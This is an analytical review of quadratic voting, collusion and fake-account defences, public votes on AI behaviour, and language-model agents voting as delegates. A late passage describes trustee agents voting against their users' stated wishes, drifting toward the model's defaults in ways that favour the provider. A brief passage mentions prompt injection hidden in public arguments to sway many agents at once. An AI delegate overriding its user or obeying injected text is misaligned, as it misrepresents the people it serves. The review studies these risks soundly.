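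Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". One said a project with many friends could "farm" the system by having its supporters donate in every round. Another thought the problem partly corrected itself, because projects that attracted attention but delivered nothing eventually lost support.

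Most of these complaints were about marketing and friendship, not fraud. Miller and colleagues explain them with a theorem. Quadratic funding gives a project the ideal amount if donors care only about their own benefit. If a donor also cares about a friend's benefit, she gives more. The friend's own donation already reflects that benefit, so the formula counts it twice and gives the project too much. The same problem could arise in the AI vote if patients' relatives spent credits on medicine for the patients' sake, even if nobody had made a deal.

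The interviews show that experienced organisers saw a problem, but Miller and colleagues give no figure for how much of the money went to fake or colluding donors.

### Looking for hidden blocs

*DAO Decentralization* (2023), by James Austgen and colleagues, introduced voting-bloc entropy, which Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues developed further. It measures how evenly tokens are spread over blocs of voters whose interests align across many votes. The simplest version is −log₂ of the largest bloc's share of all tokens, so the score is 0 if one bloc holds everything, 1 if the largest holds half, and 2 if the largest holds a quarter.

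Suppose one person holds 40% of a DAO's tokens and nobody else holds more than 5%. If she splits her tokens among 400 accounts, a measure that treats each account as a separate person rises from 1.3 to 4.3, wrongly suggesting that power has become much more dispersed. Voting-bloc entropy stays at 1.3, as long as the method groups her accounts together.

Nobody can observe interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues infer them from voting records, sorting voters into three blocs over each run of ten proposals. They tested the method on Uniswap, which holds a preliminary vote on a proposal and then a final one. Discussion between the two votes should bring members closer together. As expected, the average score fell from 0.78 to 0.66, which corresponds to the largest bloc growing from about 58% of tokens to 63%.

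This test shows that the measure detects agreement, but Uniswap members were supposed to agree after discussing a proposal. A stronger test would use votes in which investigators already knew who had colluded. The largest bloc may also consist of people who rarely vote, because the method also groups them together. Fábrega and colleagues call such a group an "inactivity whale" and point out that delegation can make power less concentrated by dividing the group's tokens among several delegates.

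An AI developer could use the measure to flag voting patterns for review, such as two thousand new accounts casting identical ballots on every question. But patients with the same illness might also vote alike, and the measure couldn't show which group was genuine.

### Checking that each account is a person

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* calls identity verification the clearest remedy for fraud. It also recommends audits, with penalties much larger than the fraud to make up for undetected cases. "Proof of personhood" systems try to give each person exactly one credential. According to Bennett and colleagues, Worldcoin does this by scanning people's bodies, BrightID by examining who knows whom, and Gitcoin Passport by collecting evidence of identity from other sources. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) reports that Gitcoin asks users to link social media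 accounts and pay some tokens.

Bennett and colleagues see a three-way conflict between privacy, inclusion and resistance to attack. Strict checks require sensitive information and exclude people who can't or won't provide it, while lax checks let attackers collect credentials. On the medical question, patients may be especially reluctant to identify themselves to a company that will then hold a record of their illness and vote. A credential protects a vote only if it costs more to obtain than an attacker expects to gain by using it.

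*Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* notes that even a perfect identity check does not prevent collusion. A check that confirms each account belongs to a different person cannot detect whether anyone paid those people for their votes.

Higher fees would make fake accounts more expensive, but they would also deter real users who have little money. A fee that rose with each additional account a person opened would work better against large attacks. However, the developer could charge it only if it knew which accounts belonged to the same person, and then it could close the extra ones.

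Bennett and colleagues also suggest adding a second test to quadratic voting. In one version, a proposal must also pass a vote under a different rule. If the developer chose an ordinary majority vote, anyone using fake accounts would have to win both votes, but the thirty patients who outvoted seventy others in the earlier example could never win. The other version requires support from a minimum number of verified people. A strongly affected minority could still win, and users who didn't want to verify their identity could take part in the main vote.

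### Ballots that a voter cannot prove

A ballot is receipt-free if the voter can't prove to anyone how she voted, even if she wants to. She can take a buyer's money and still vote as she likes, so buyers have less reason to pay. Georgescu and colleagues consider receipt-freeness the main defence against collusion. They mention end-to-end verifiable voting, which lets people check the count. Sunoo Park and Ronald Rivest have applied it to quadratic votes.

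A secret ballot doesn't stop vote buying if the buyer watches the voter fill it in on her phone. For this reason, Estonia lets people vote online more than once and counts only the last vote. Li and Pournaras point out that a watcher may be able to see that someone has voted again. Under their sealed delegation, the watcher can't tell until the count whether a new submission changed anything.

The DAO voting platform Snapshot also hides votes until voting closes and then reveals them. Fábrega and colleagues doubt that this fully prevents people from following influential members, because those members can still see afterwards how everyone voted. A vote buyer could also wait for the reveal before paying. A developer that wanted receipt-free ballots would have to keep individual ballots secret permanently and publish only the totals. Even without a name, a ballot that divides 100 credits among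 many questions can be unusual enough to identify the voter.

Receipt-free ballots work best against strangers who buy votes. They do little against friends who trust one another, and nothing against one person who controls all the accounts. A buyer can also promise to pay a group only if its side wins, which requires no proof of how anyone voted.

### Discounts for people who are close to one another

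Miller and colleagues designed a formula for Gitcoin that gives less weight to agreement among people who belong to the same groups. For each pair of groups, it leaves out anyone who belongs to both, adds up the remaining donations from each group, and multiplies the two sums. The square root of the result goes towards the project's subsidy, so a pair adds nothing if only one side donates.

Suppose four people each give $25 to a project, and each person belongs to only one group. Before Gitcoin scales the amounts to fit the pool, the subsidy depends on their groups:

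| How the four donors are grouped | Subsidy |
|---|---|
| Four separate groups | $300 |
| Two groups of two | $100 |
| One group of four | $0 |

With four separate groups, the subsidy is the same as under ordinary quadratic funding. The project keeps the $100 in donations in every case.

Gitcoin knew little about its donors' social ties, so Miller and colleagues treated each project's donors as a group. Someone who gave to several projects belonged to each group in proportion to her donations. Organisers could choose this formula, the original or a mixture of the two. Of the 38 rounds after the new formula's introduction in late 2023, 32 used it or a mixture, and those rounds distributed about $4 million of the roughly $4.5 million total.

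All eight interviewees preferred the new formula for dividing the money, but half worried that it would discourage people from taking part, since a small donation no longer reliably attracted a large subsidy. One objected that it gave less weight to people who had independently concluded that the same projects were good. Miller and colleagues designed the formula themselves, and the organisers' approval is better evidence that it suited Gitcoin than that it stopped collusion. In simulations with 25 donors and one project, it produced at least as much total welfare as the original formula, but the simulated donors didn't try to manipulate it.

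Attackers who knew how the developer defined groups could try to make their accounts look unconnected. Genuine communities would have less reason to hide their connections, so the discount might affect honest people most.

This is a serious problem for the medical question. Patients who share an illness may belong to the same forum and want the same rule because it affects them in the same way. Quadratic voting is supposed to give their strong feelings more weight, but a discount for closeness would take some of that weight away. How much they lost would depend heavily on how voters were grouped. Miller and colleagues suggest grouping a city's voters by neighbourhood or tax bracket. If the developer grouped users by country, patients around the world would keep most of their influence, but if it grouped them by medical condition, they would lose much of it.

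Before discounting any votes, the developer could check closely connected accounts. Patients who passed the check would keep their full votes, and the developer could remove accounts that turned out to belong to the same person. This would cost more than applying a formula, and users would have to trust the developer's investigators even though the developer has its own interest in the result.

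## Experiments that put AI behaviour to a quadratic vote

Two experiments have let people vote on how an AI system should behave and compared quadratic voting with another voting rule. Both used Inclusive.AI, a website for discussion and voting that university researchers built with one of OpenAI's ten grants for democratic experiments. The paper *Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, describes a vote by 183 people on stereotypes in generated images. *Aligning AI with Public Values*, a 2025 conference paper by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, reports a vote by 114 Americans on how a language model should interpret political video.

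The researchers recruited the participants, and no developer had promised to follow the results, so nobody had much reason to trade votes or open a second account. The experiments therefore show how people use and judge a quadratic ballot on AI, but not how well one would withstand the attacks an open vote would attract.

### From a conversation to a vote

The image study began with pictures that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". A chatbot asked each participant whether they wanted the scene presented differently, then asked follow-up questions to clarify the answer. Participants then discussed the subject in a forum and finally voted on how to update the model.

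The video study followed the same order. Participants saw a six-minute clip from a 2020 US presidential debate, which ten journalists and other media specialists had helped the researchers choose. They also saw ChatGPT's interpretation of the clip and told a chatbot whether they found it useful. They then joined a live group chat and had 48 hours to vote.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions, which combined two voting rules with two ways of distributing tokens. The tokens worked like voice credits. Under weighted voting, which the researchers sometimes call "ranked" voting, each token counted as one vote, as on a cumulative ballot. In two conditions, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other two, 20% of the people held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

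The conditions with equal tokens compare a quadratic and a linear rule for converting tokens into votes, which is the comparison Cavaillé and colleagues suggested. But the researchers had no second measure of how much participants cared, such as a donation, so they couldn't check which rule measured preference intensity better.

Participants also voted on only one question, so their tokens couldn't show how much it mattered to them compared with other questions. Some people in the image study were blind. Sharma and colleagues mention a public outcry among blind users after Be My AI, a service that describes photographs, stopped describing the people in them. A blind participant who felt strongly about that change couldn't give up influence over generated pictures to gain more say on photo descriptions.

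### What people wanted done about stereotypes

The ballot in the image study had four options. For each participant, the researchers calculated the share of tokens that went to each option, then averaged these shares within each condition:

| | Keep the current model | Use additional information about the user | Track and apply the user's preferences | Add flags or tags to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
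| Quadratic, equal tokens | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |

These figures cover the 102 people in the first round, with 24 to 27 in each of the four conditions. Tracking preferences had the largest average share in every condition, yet Sharma and colleagues say in their abstract that different voting configurations led to different winners.

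The voting rule affected how people divided their tokens in a joint test of all four shares (p = 0.022, meaning a difference this large would appear about 2% of the time if the rule had no effect). The main change was that quadratic voters gave 11 percentage points less to using additional information about the user.

Only about half of those 11 points went to other options. The rest are missing from the table, whose rows add up to between 84% and 93%, although they should add up to 100% by the researchers' definition of a share. Unspent tokens or missing ballots could explain the gap, which is larger under quadratic voting. If so, part of the rule's apparent effect on people's choices was an effect on how many tokens they used.

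The result also weakened when Sharma and colleagues allowed for an interaction, meaning that the effect of the voting rule could depend on how the tokens were distributed. The p-value for the rule rose to 0.107, and nothing else in the analysis was significant. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it may seem, because with the coding they describe, this analysis tests the rule only in the conditions with unequal tokens, which had 49 people. They suspect that a larger sample might make the effect significant.

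The result for the interaction contains an error. The table gives a test value of 0.009, which should correspond to an F statistic (the number that determines the p-value) of about 0.22. The printed F statistic is 0.637, and both it and the p-value are identical to those for token distribution in the previous table. Someone probably copied the wrong numbers, so readers can't tell from the table whether the effect of the rule depended on the tokens.

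In a separate analysis of blind users, Sharma and colleagues report that token distribution significantly affected the vote, but their p-value is 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The forum discussions make all these comparisons less certain. Participants talked only with others in the same condition, so one persuasive person could have shifted a whole group's votes. In statistical tests that treat each participant as independent, that person's influence would then look like an effect of the voting rule. The video study partly avoided this problem by assigning people to a voting rule after the discussions.

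### How the winner can change when preferences don't

Average shares count every participant equally, but the vote counted tokens or their square roots. Suppose 25 people have 2,500 tokens between them. Five early adopters have 400 each and the other twenty have 25 each. Four of the early adopters put everything on flags, and everybody else puts everything on tracking:

| | People | Weighted votes | Quadratic votes |
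|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Tracking | 21 | 900 | 120 |

Flags win under weighted voting, but tracking wins under quadratic voting, even though voters' preferences are the same. The average share for tracking is 84% in both cases. Quadratic voting reduces the early adopters' share of the vote from 80% to 50% here, because someone with sixteen times as many tokens as another voter casts only four times as many votes.

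The winner can also differ from the option with the largest average share when everyone has the same number of tokens. Suppose ten people have 100 tokens each. Four put all of theirs on tracking, and the other six each put 64 on flags and 36 on keeping the current model. Tracking receives the most tokens (400, compared with 384 for flags), but flags win by 48 quadratic votes to 40, because the square root favours an option that many people support with part of their budget.

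Under weighted voting with equal tokens, the option with the largest average share should also win, so tracking should have won the first round in that condition. A different option could have won in the other conditions. Sharma and colleagues show the winners in a chart, but they don't give the vote totals in the text or say there which options the people with many tokens supported.

When tokens were distributed unequally, about five people held 80% of them. A different random draw could have given those tokens to people with other opinions and produced another winner. Each condition also had only one vote per round, so a difference between winners is weak evidence about the rules.

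### What should an AI tell people about a debate?

In the video study, the four options were to keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions and sentiment. Sharma and colleagues report these average shares:

| | Keep the current model | More specific facts | User feedback | Emotions and sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
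| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

More specific facts had the largest average share in every condition, so by this measure the voting rule didn't change the top choice. The lead was smallest, at less than two percentage points, under quadratic voting with unequal tokens. That condition had only thirty people, so replacing a few of them could have put emotions first.

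Sharma and colleagues describe the preference for facts and emotions in the vote itself as stable across the two rules, although their abstract says that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". Their significant results for quadratic voting concern what people thought of the process.

They also say that early adopters influenced the outcome when tokens were unequal, because the gap between emotions and feedback narrowed from about 11 to 9 points under quadratic voting, and from 10 to 5 under weighted voting. But these averages count each person once, however many tokens they hold, so the early adopters' extra power can't have caused the change. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance in such small groups.

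The vote also hid some disagreement. In the group chats, one participant called fact-checking crucial, another didn't want it in a video analysis, and a third pointed out that fact-checkers can be biased. All three could have supported "more specific facts", so a developer who acted on the result would still have to decide whether the AI should correct a candidate.

The participants' political leanings may also have affected the result. About 51% of participants leaned Democratic and 22% Republican. Republicans gave less to facts (p = 0.084) and more to user feedback (p = 0.054) than Democrats did. Neither difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, though Sharma and colleagues later discuss both as findings. A sample with more Republicans might have given facts a smaller lead.

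### Equal tokens and the feeling of equality

After voting, participants rated statements about the process on a five-point scale. Some statements measured ideas from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project that assesses how democratic each country is.

In the video study, people in the conditions with equal tokens rated political equality 0.81 points higher than people in the unequal ones. The abstract gives quadratic voting credit for strengthening this perception, but the text of the published paper includes only the figure for equal tokens. The missing figure is in an earlier version by Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *From Experts to the Public*. The table below puts it beside the results of the image study:

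| | Quadratic voting, image study | Quadratic voting, video study | Equal tokens, video study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political equality | +0.26 (p = 0.068) | +0.49 (p = 0.037) | +0.81 (p < 0.001) |
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 (p = 0.059) | +0.25 (p = 0.036) | no figure given |

Quadratic voting seems to have made people feel somewhat more equal in both studies, but giving everyone the same number of tokens had a larger and more certain effect. The results for liberal democracy point in opposite directions.

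Comparing two design features on ten aspects of democracy requires twenty tests, and about one of them would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.0025. The effect of equal tokens on political equality would still be significant, but the two effects of quadratic voting would not.

It's also unclear what the ratings measure. The 2024 version's questionnaire had two statements about political equality: that wealthy people have no more political influence than ordinary citizens, and that all ethnic and religious groups have equal rights and influence. Neither mentions the vote. One of the two statements about liberal democracy was that AI models would operate without interference from the development team. Someone could disagree with that statement and still think the ballot was fair.

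In the image study, people who used quadratic voting rated the method 0.39 points fairer than those who used weighted voting (p = 0.037). But they gave lower ratings for participatory democracy (−0.22, p = 0.044) and civil liberties (−0.20, p = 0.022). Sharma and colleagues emphasise that quadratic voting with equal tokens was the most democratic combination. The interaction results partly support this claim, since people in that condition were more likely to find the voting method a meaningful way to include their voice.

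Some coefficients have signs that don't match their descriptions. The image study reports that people found the process more decisive when tokens were equal, but the coefficient is negative (−0.43). The wording of the question may explain this. In the later study, people rated the statement that the process was "indecisive", so a lower score meant a more decisive process. If the image study used the same wording, the description is right and the chart's "decisive" label is wrong.

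That explanation doesn't work for the statement that the process was good at maintaining order, which has the same positive wording in both studies. Sharma and colleagues say that quadratic voters agreed with it more, but give a coefficient of −0.33. They also describe the effect of equal tokens as positive, but give a coefficient of −0.31. Either the descriptions are wrong or the researchers reversed the scale without saying so. Until they clarify this, these two results can't be used as evidence for either side.

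A similar problem affects the video study's strongest result for quadratic voting. The published paper reports that quadratic voting raised agreement by 0.48 points with a statement that the distribution of voting power "would not" lead to an unexpected outcome. But the questionnaire in the earlier version says that the distribution "can" lead to one. The published label suggests that the researchers reversed the answers before the analysis. If they didn't, the increase would mean that quadratic voting made people more worried about an unexpected outcome.

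Assuming that they did, the interaction coefficient of 1.15 implies that quadratic voting raised the rating by about one point when tokens were equal and hardly changed it when they weren't. A developer that adopted quadratic voting but gave some users far more credits than others might therefore gain little of the reassurance that participants reported.

Sharma and colleagues also report that most participants were satisfied with the process under every rule, with average scores between 3.89 and 4.17 out of 5. According to the 2024 version, those averages come from the statement about maintaining order. Quadratic voting with unequal tokens had the highest average, and quadratic voting with equal tokens had the lowest.

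### Small groups and fixed options

With both rounds combined, the image study had 44 to 47 people in each condition, and the video study had 27 to 30. With groups this small, a test can reliably detect only large effects. For the more popular options in the video study, a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in token shares between people is typical. With that much variation, two groups of 28 would have to differ by about 19 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same reliability would take nearly 400 people per group.

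The number of participants is uncertain. *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, the project's web page, lists 235 participants for the image experiments, 52 more than the report. A pilot with 56 people may account for most of the difference.

The image study aimed to include people whom AI developers often overlook. Half of the participants came from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and half were based in the United States. But 73% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 52% used an AI assistant almost every day. People with less education or no regular internet access might find a quadratic ballot harder to use and might want different things from an image generator.

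The researchers also wrote the options. In the image study they based these on participants' discussions, but no option covered what the model should draw when it knows nothing about the user, although participants had disagreed about this. Some thought a nurse should usually be a woman because most nurses are, and others wanted several pictures to choose from. The options also left out questions of social propriety that participants from the Global South had raised, such as whether the nurse was standing too close to the CEO.

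Two of the options overlapped, because a model that tracks users' preferences already uses additional information about them. Together they received between 48% and 58% of the tokens. Some participants had worried that personalised images would invade their privacy or show them less of other cultures. They could vote to keep the current model or to add flags, but not to limit tracking.

A pilot of the video study with 20 people led the researchers to replace two options, "Context-Aware Adaptation" and "Advanced Modality Integration Technique", with the ones about facts and emotions. The new options were much easier to understand. A vote for the old ones would have been hard to interpret under any voting rule.

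Some of the conclusions go beyond what the experiments compared. Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants significantly more influence than a one-person-one-vote system would have, but neither study tested such a system. They also suggest that the process could satisfy people more than decisions by a small group at an AI company would, but no participants judged such a decision.

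### What happened to the models

Neither study reports any change to DALL·E or ChatGPT as a result of the votes. Participants in the image study gave an average of 6.14 out of 7 to the statement that the researchers' process would use their input appropriately to design a model reflecting informed public consensus. One participant, however, doubted that developers would "do the right thing", because of time limits or the work involved in meeting disabled people's needs. Some people in the video study were also sceptical, and its researchers recommended government guidelines and audits to check that developers comply.

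People therefore gave these high ratings before anyone had carried out or ignored the results of the vote. They might judge the same vote quite differently a year later, after seeing what the developer did. The blockchain tools behind Inclusive.AI can give auditors a record of the votes, but they would also need to inspect the model to know whether the developer had followed the results.

Sharma and colleagues propose adding Inclusive.AI to ChatGPT as a plugin. A user who objected to an answer could press a button to challenge it, discuss it with others and vote on improvements. They haven't tested this. The people who pressed the button would be those who disliked an answer, so the votes would leave out most users who were content with it.

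OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, the announcement of a 2024 online event, describes a process the company was designing to collect outside input and use it to train its models. This plan didn't commit the company to acting on the Inclusive.AI votes.

As of October 2026, no other published trial appears to have put AI behaviour to a quadratic vote. Other consultations have used simpler ballots. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), for example, people marked proposed chatbot rules "agree", "disagree" or "pass".

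There also appears to be no published trial in which people delegated their votes on AI behaviour. Sharma and colleagues name liquid democracy among the methods that DAOs could bring to AI governance, but they tested only quadratic and weighted voting. Their conditions with unequal tokens come closest to delegation, because a few people had many times the voting power of the rest, but the researchers chose those people at random. A delegate gets her extra votes from people who chose her and can take them back, so participants might find her power more acceptable.

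A trial of delegation could reuse most of the Inclusive.AI design. After the group discussion, participants could delegate their vote to someone whose arguments they had read, then fill in their own ballot, which the researchers would keep but not count. Comparing these ballots with the delegates' votes would show how often delegates voted as their delegators would have. On a question such as how an AI should describe a political debate, that would be more useful than knowing how satisfied people were with the process.

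## AI agents as delegates

A language model can also serve as a delegate. A user with no time to vote on medical advice could let one vote for her after telling it her views, showing it her past votes or answering its interview questions. César Hidalgo proposed such personal agents in 2018 under the name "augmented democracy". *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) distinguishes the idea from a single AI politician, because each citizen would control their own agent.

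Political parties save voters effort by bundling many policies into one programme, but few voters like every policy in it. A personal AI agent could save voters the same effort and still vote on each policy separately. The developer in the invented case might use agents to hear from the 920,000 users who didn't answer.

### Predicting a vote or improving on it

An AI agent can try to cast the vote its user would have cast, or the vote it judges best for her. Researchers can score the first kind of agent by comparing its vote with the user's own. The second kind acts as an expert on her behalf, and may be doing its job when it votes against her wishes. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the second kind a "trustee", a term from the old debate about whether members of parliament should follow their constituents or their own judgement.

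Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write profiles of a hundred imaginary Americans, then had four models vote on their behalf on 15 proposals. As predictors, the models estimated how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how each outcome would affect the person in the short and long term, and a formula combined the scores.

Suppose a trustee gives the strict rule on medical advice 40 points for the short term and 70 for the long term, and the permissive rule 60 and 55. The agent votes for the strict rule if the long term gets more than 57% of the weight. A user might never learn that this weighting determined her vote.

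On the ten proposals that experts dispute, trustee votes moved towards the model's default, the answer it gives without a voter profile. Claude Sonnet's predicted votes matched its default 57% of the time, while its trustee votes matched it 72% of the time when the long term counted most. Across the models, agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62% for votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles.

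Trustee votes mostly moved towards the expert view on five proposals with an expert consensus, including ones on vaccination and carbon emissions. But the models' defaults already agreed with the experts on all five, so the experiment can't distinguish good judgement from a general drift towards the default. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served them well.

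Even an agent that follows its user's stated views may not vote as she does. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views and priorities of 6,022 German voters and had it recommend a party to each. For a slim majority, the recommended party was closer to their views than the one they had supported. Some of these voters may have misunderstood the parties, and others may have cared more about competence or the candidates. An agent built from such a person's opinions could vote differently from one built from her past votes.

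### How well models predict people's votes

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes, making 8,719 choices in all. Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning.

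LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon were right 69% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that the rule couldn't choose between them, the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time.

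The models in this test weren't given any of a person's earlier choices, so they based their predictions on the type of person. They may also have learned which proposals nearly everyone liked. Always picking the more popular proposal would be a harder baseline to beat than the bundle rule. All six models predicted the choices of liberals and graduates more accurately than those of other people, and some often changed their answer when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

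Longer ballots are much harder to predict. In *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 filled in ballots for 180 Zurich students, who had each picked five of 24 city projects. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical ballots), two random ballots would average about 0.13. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.18 without information about the individual student. With a description of the student's interests and district, it scored 0.30, which means it matched little more than two of the five choices.

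GPT-4 also took the descriptions too literally, and gave more votes to the students' own districts and favourite kinds of project than the students themselves did. If the developer used voice credits, an agent that knew its user was a patient might similarly put too many credits on medicine.

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) found a similar gap between short and long ballots. They tested six language models, ranging from GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1. The models' agreement with people's real votes averaged 84.5% in American presidential elections, but 28% in a survey about city projects in Aarau and 5.7% in the city's actual vote. A conventional neural network that used the same personal information did slightly better than the language models.

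The developer's choice between two medical rules looks more like the presidential elections than the Aarau ballot. But a voter's ideology is a good predictor of which presidential candidate she prefers, and probably a much weaker predictor of how blunt she wants an assistant to be.

### What changes with newer models

The most recent of these prediction tests gives little evidence that better models solve the problem. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B predict how Americans had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, using profiles that listed each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For 5,141 voters from 2020, Claude was right 84.8% of the time and Llama 85.8%.

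The larger and newer model did no better, so the profiles may be the limiting factor. A list of six facts often leaves out a person's reasons for voting. More personal information might help. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), a proposal for AI proxies at company meetings, cites earlier research in which such information made predictions more accurate and less biased. An interview could supply it, but would take some of the time the agent was meant to save.

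High overall accuracy also hid large errors about particular groups. Claude's estimate of the total Democratic vote share in 2020 was only 3.1 percentage points off, but it underestimated the Democratic share among men by 10.6 points and overestimated it among women by 3.5. The estimated gap between men and women was more than three times the actual gap.

Removing gender from the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%, while removing race raised its average error for racial groups by about the same proportion. Neither change noticeably affected overall accuracy. Whoever decides what information an agent gets about its user can therefore change which groups it misrepresents, and this won't show up in overall accuracy. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community increased the errors, doubling Claude's error for Native Americans in 2020, though that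 group had only 89 people.

The conditions also favoured prediction. The elections were over before the companies released the models, so the training data could include years of analysis of who had voted for whom. The test left out people who hadn't voted, the group the developer most wants to reach.

### Whether the voting rule absorbs the errors

An agent can misjudge many individuals without changing the result if its mistakes cancel out. Majumdar and colleagues found that, in Aarau, agents reproduced the winning projects much better than they reproduced individual ballots, particularly under proportional rules. One of these rules, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among voters and spends each voter's share only on projects that voter supported.

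Under two proportional rules, the agents' results agreed with the human results by 69.9% on average, which was 31.6% higher than under the usual method of funding the most popular projects until the money runs out. Part of the advantage came from the method of equal shares choosing more projects, but an advantage remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winning projects.

However, equal shares is stable even without AI. Majumdar and colleagues report that 84% of the winning projects stayed the same when 80% of the voters abstained. Cheap projects need little support to win, so many of them still win after almost any change to the ballots. For the same reason, most of the winning projects will stay the same even if many predictions are wrong.

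This protection depends on having many winners, but the developer must choose either the strict or the permissive rule and can't give each group of users a share of the result.

### A million agents built on one model

Suppose 52% of the 920,000 silent users would prefer the permissive rule. Their agents are right about 85% of the time, and the strict rule is still 4,000 votes ahead among the people who voted for themselves. Everything depends on the direction of the agents' mistakes:

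| | Silent users' votes for permissive | Silent users' votes for strict | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users vote themselves | 478,400 | 441,600 | Permissive |
| Agents misread 15% of each side | 472,880 | 447,120 | Permissive |
| Agents misread 20% of permissive users and 10% of strict ones | 426,880 | 493,120 | Strict |

Agents' mistakes shrink the permissive side's lead if they are equally common in both directions, but reverse the result if they lean against that side. Adding more agents with the same bias only makes the wrong winner look more secure.

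Asking each agent several times doesn't help much either. When Qi and colleagues ran every prediction five times, Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people. Using a second company's model may not help enough. In all three elections, Claude and Llama both underestimated the Democratic share among men and among people with no more than a high school education.

On a common-interest question, such as which warning text prevents more wrong doses, shared errors also undermine the jury theorem. If the average correlation between any two votes is ρ, then n votes are about as informative as

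n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million votes carry about as much information as a hundred. The prediction experiments didn't estimate ρ for personal agents, but it is unlikely to be close to zero if all the agents learned about warnings from the same training data.

A cap on voting weight wouldn't address the problem unless all agents sharing a model counted as one delegate, because each agent casts only one vote.

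Running many users' agents on the same model also exposes them to the same attacks. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies prompt injection, the manipulation of a model through text it reads. A campaigner could hide instructions to the model in a public argument for the permissive rule. If this worked on one user's agent, it would probably work on many others.

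### When the model helps decide its own rules

Fulay and colleagues warn that trustee agents could concentrate power in the hands of model providers. A provider influences an agent's votes through training, hidden instructions and the agent's default answers when it knows little about its user. Gudiño and colleagues think competition reduces this risk, because people can switch to another model. But users have to notice a bias before they can escape it, and one vote rarely gives them enough evidence to detect it.

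An AI developer may have a stake in the outcome of a vote on AI behaviour. A permissive rule might bring it more customers, while a strict one might protect it from lawsuits. If the developer's own model votes for users who don't vote themselves, the developer can influence both the question on the ballot and the votes cast.

This conflict can arise without any dishonesty. Suppose the assistant already follows the strict rule because its training rewarded it for sending people to a doctor. The same training could make its agents more likely to judge the strict rule best for their users. If the strict rule won, the next model would learn from that result and might help decide the next vote. The rule would then gain support partly because it was already in place.

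The experiments by Fulay and colleagues didn't include questions about AI, but they show how large a drift towards a model's default can be. Claude Sonnet's 15-point shift, applied to 920,000 silent users, would change 138,000 votes. Agents that only predict their users' votes should be less prone to this drift, although they also need some default when a user's profile contains nothing relevant.

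The developer could reduce the conflict of interest by letting users choose agents from companies with no interest in the result, and by publishing the agents' vote totals separately. It could also pay a random sample of users to vote for themselves and compare their ballots with their agents' predictions. This would reveal any bias on the question being voted on. But the other agents might not be needed, since a good sample of a few thousand people would already show fairly accurately what the silent users wanted.

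Gudiño and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Adding predicted votes helped greatly when they started with a sample of 5% of the participants, or about 13 people. It helped much less with a sample of 25%, and they describe the method as effective for samples below about 30%.

### What an agent offers someone who would not vote

The argument for agents is stronger if they are meant to give each person a say, not just to estimate public opinion. Without an agent, a user who can't spare an hour has no vote. An agent also works for only one person, so bribing its user buys one vote, whereas bribing a pharmacist who is a popular delegate might buy thousands.

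Human delegates are imperfect representatives too. Members of the German Pirate Party had agreed with their future delegates on only 61% of earlier proposals. The accuracy of around 70% in the Brazilian experiment doesn't prove that AI agents would do better, because the experiment used different questions and a different measure. Still, a fair test would probably compare agents with the delegates people actually choose.

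Majumdar and colleagues tested whether agents could make up for low turnout. They removed the ballots of Aarau residents who seemed likely to abstain, then had agents vote in their place. The agents recovered some of the agreement with the full result that was lost when the ballots were removed. Under equal shares, they recovered up to 50% more when they replaced up to three-quarters of the less engaged residents than when they replaced residents chosen at random. But all these residents had actually voted. Those who don't vote may have different preferences, and there are no ballots to check the agents against.

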